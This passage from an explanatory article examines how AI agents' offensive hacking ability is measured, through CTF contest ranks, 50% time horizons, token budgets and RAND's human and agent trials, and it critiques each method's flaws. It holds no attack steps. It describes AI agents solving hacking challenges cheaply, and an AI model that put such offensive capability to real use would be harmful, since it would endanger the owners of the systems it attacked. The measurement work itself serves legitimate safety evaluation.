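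2. Decide which people count as experts. The field ranged from casual players to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov used a team's place on the scoreboard as a measure of its expertise.
3. Record whether AI solved each challenge.
4. Fit a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
5. Find the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's method uses a logistic curve, like the difficulty model described earlier, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. One way to write it is

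chance = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2. For a horizon of one hour and b = 1, chosen here for simplicity, the curve gives these chances:

| Human time | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

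Petrov and Volkov estimated a horizon of about one hour, which means that an agent fails half of the challenges that take people an hour. Their abstract says that AI agents can "reliably" solve challenges that take people an hour or less, which is too strong. In the table, an agent with a one-hour horizon reaches an 80% success rate only on challenges that take people 15 minutes.

It's also unclear whose solving time the one-hour figure describes. The text refers to a median contest participant, but the chart behind the estimate uses the top 1% of human teams, which is about 81 teams if the percentage refers to registered teams and 40 if it refers to active ones. Petrov and Volkov may have taken the median time within that group. If so, the AI could solve half the challenges that took some of the best teams an hour, which is more impressive than the text suggests.

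They also repeated the calculation with other definitions of an expert and found estimates of "a similar order of magnitude". Estimates of 40 minutes and three hours would both fit that description.

### Problems with the human times

Only teams that solved a challenge have a time for it. If one team solves a challenge in an hour and nine others give up after six hours each, the challenge's recorded time is one hour. Hard challenges therefore look shorter than they are, and an AI that fails them gets a time horizon that is too low. Using only the top teams reduces this problem, because fewer of them give up.

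Breaks, by contrast, make the recorded time longer than the time spent working. A player who downloads a file on Friday night, goes to bed and solves the challenge after an hour's work on Saturday may have a recorded time of ten or eleven hours. In a five-day contest, many solvers of the harder challenges probably slept before they finished. If a player downloads every challenge at the start, as the one at BSidesSF did with a script, the recorded time for all of them starts then.

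Organisers could try to measure working time instead of clock time. In their penetration-testing study, Lin and colleagues counted a participant as active if they had typed something within a three-minute window. This excludes sleep, but also long stretches of reading or thinking. They found that active time didn't correlate with success. Clock time also doesn't account for the number of people working, since three people who spend an hour on one challenge have done three hours of work.

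One contest also provides few data points. Suppose an agent with a true one-hour horizon tries ten challenges that each take people an hour. It will usually solve between two and eight. On the curve above, solving two would suggest a horizon of 15 minutes, and solving eight would suggest four hours. Cyber Apocalypse had 62 challenges of different lengths, which narrows the range, but CAI solved only 20 of them and the other agents solved no more than five.

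The AI results also have problems. Palisade's agents couldn't work properly with remote machines, and CAI's developers switched it off after three hours. If the calculation treats every unsolved challenge as a failure, it includes some failures that have nothing to do with how long the challenge takes a person. Because these errors bias the estimate in different directions, "one hour" is best read as somewhere between 15 minutes and several hours.

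Another estimate from 2025 was ten times lower. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes on hacking tasks. Peters estimated the human times instead of measuring them, and based many of the estimates on the first team's solve time for each *Cybench* challenge. A commenter pointed out that this is the fastest time in a group, not a typical expert's time. Peters agreed that this could explain much of why the horizons were so short.

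### Hacking horizons in 2026

Both figures are now far out of date. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used 291 tasks and ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI has also published estimates, but for 80% success.

| Source | Success rate | Token budget per task | Horizon |
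|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, 2025 | 50% | – | about 1 hour |
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | – | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 2 million | about 3 hours |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | 10 million | 10.5 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | about 2 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | 80% | 50 million | about 14 hours |

Lyptus Research estimates that the horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, Palisade's estimate of one hour in March 2025 would grow to about four hours a year later, between the study's two figures, while Peters's six minutes would grow to about 26 minutes. This favours Palisade's estimate, but it is only a rough check because the studies used different tasks.

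The token budget makes a bigger difference than a year of progress at that rate. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a human needs for the same task, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, as a three-hour limit does in a contest. A time horizon reported without the token budget is about as hard to interpret as a percentile reported without the number of teams.

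Like Palisade's estimates, AISI's suffer from a shortage of long tasks with reliable human completion times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens, so these results can show that its horizon is long but can't be used to measure its length.

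None of these hacking estimates covers GPT-6.2 Astra. METR has a similar problem outside hacking. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

### RAND's comparison on the same tasks

Another option is to recruit people, give them and the agents the same tasks, and report how many of each succeed. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published both the human and the agent results of such a comparison.

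The human half is a randomised trial commissioned by AISI. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 novices and technically skilled people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps in a complete attack.

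AI access made little difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Refusals may have contributed, since half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

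Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, while the people had been allowed eight hours. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

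This result is easier to interpret than a contest rank. RAND chose the participants, so the results include the people who failed, and a reader knows what they were trying to do and how long they had. No participants signed up and forgot to play, or stopped after one easy flag to get a discount, as entrants in an open contest might.

The opponents were also fairly weak. Some had a security background, but RAND was studying people below expert level, so the result doesn't show how Claude Code would do against a good CTF team. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the harness, because the people used 2025 models as chatbots, while the 2026 test used newer models that could run commands. Testing the older models in Claude Code would help separate the two changes.

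The agent test was also flawed because one model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Resetting the machines between runs would prevent this. Claude Code solved everything, so the test can't show how much harder a task it could have managed. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests should include defenders who can detect an attack and respond.

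### Why the percentile is still worth reporting

RAND took about five months to test 157 people, while Cyber Apocalypse attracted 18,369 players in five days, all of whom entered for their own reasons. Palisade spent $7,500 on prizes for the AI teams across its two contests. Petrov and Volkov point out that organisers run hundreds of CTFs a year, so modest funding for AI tracks could produce results regularly.

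Contest challenges are new on the day, and anyone can usually inspect them afterwards. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes how a company can keep its own tests private so that models can't memorise them. Outsiders can't inspect those tests, though.

A rank is easy to understand, and anyone can check it on a public scoreboard, whereas checking a time horizon requires private logs and some statistics. So a developer should keep the percentile and report a few facts beside it. Anthropic did most of this for picoCTF in one sentence, which gave Claude's rank, the number of registered teams, the number that solved at least one challenge, and Claude's total of 32 challenges solved out of 41.

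Palisade's "top 10%" at Cyber Apocalypse needs a little more than that, because CAI played for only a small part of the contest and Palisade picked it out as the best of several entries. Ideally, the statement would also give CAI's costs and the share of human teams that solved its hardest challenge. The published figures are enough for this version:

In March 2025, the AI agent CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day hacking contest open to beginners and experts. Its developers ran it for only three hours. Of the 8,129 teams that registered, 3,994 solved at least one challenge, and CAI ranked 859th among those (top 21.5%). The other three AI entries solved five, three and two challenges.
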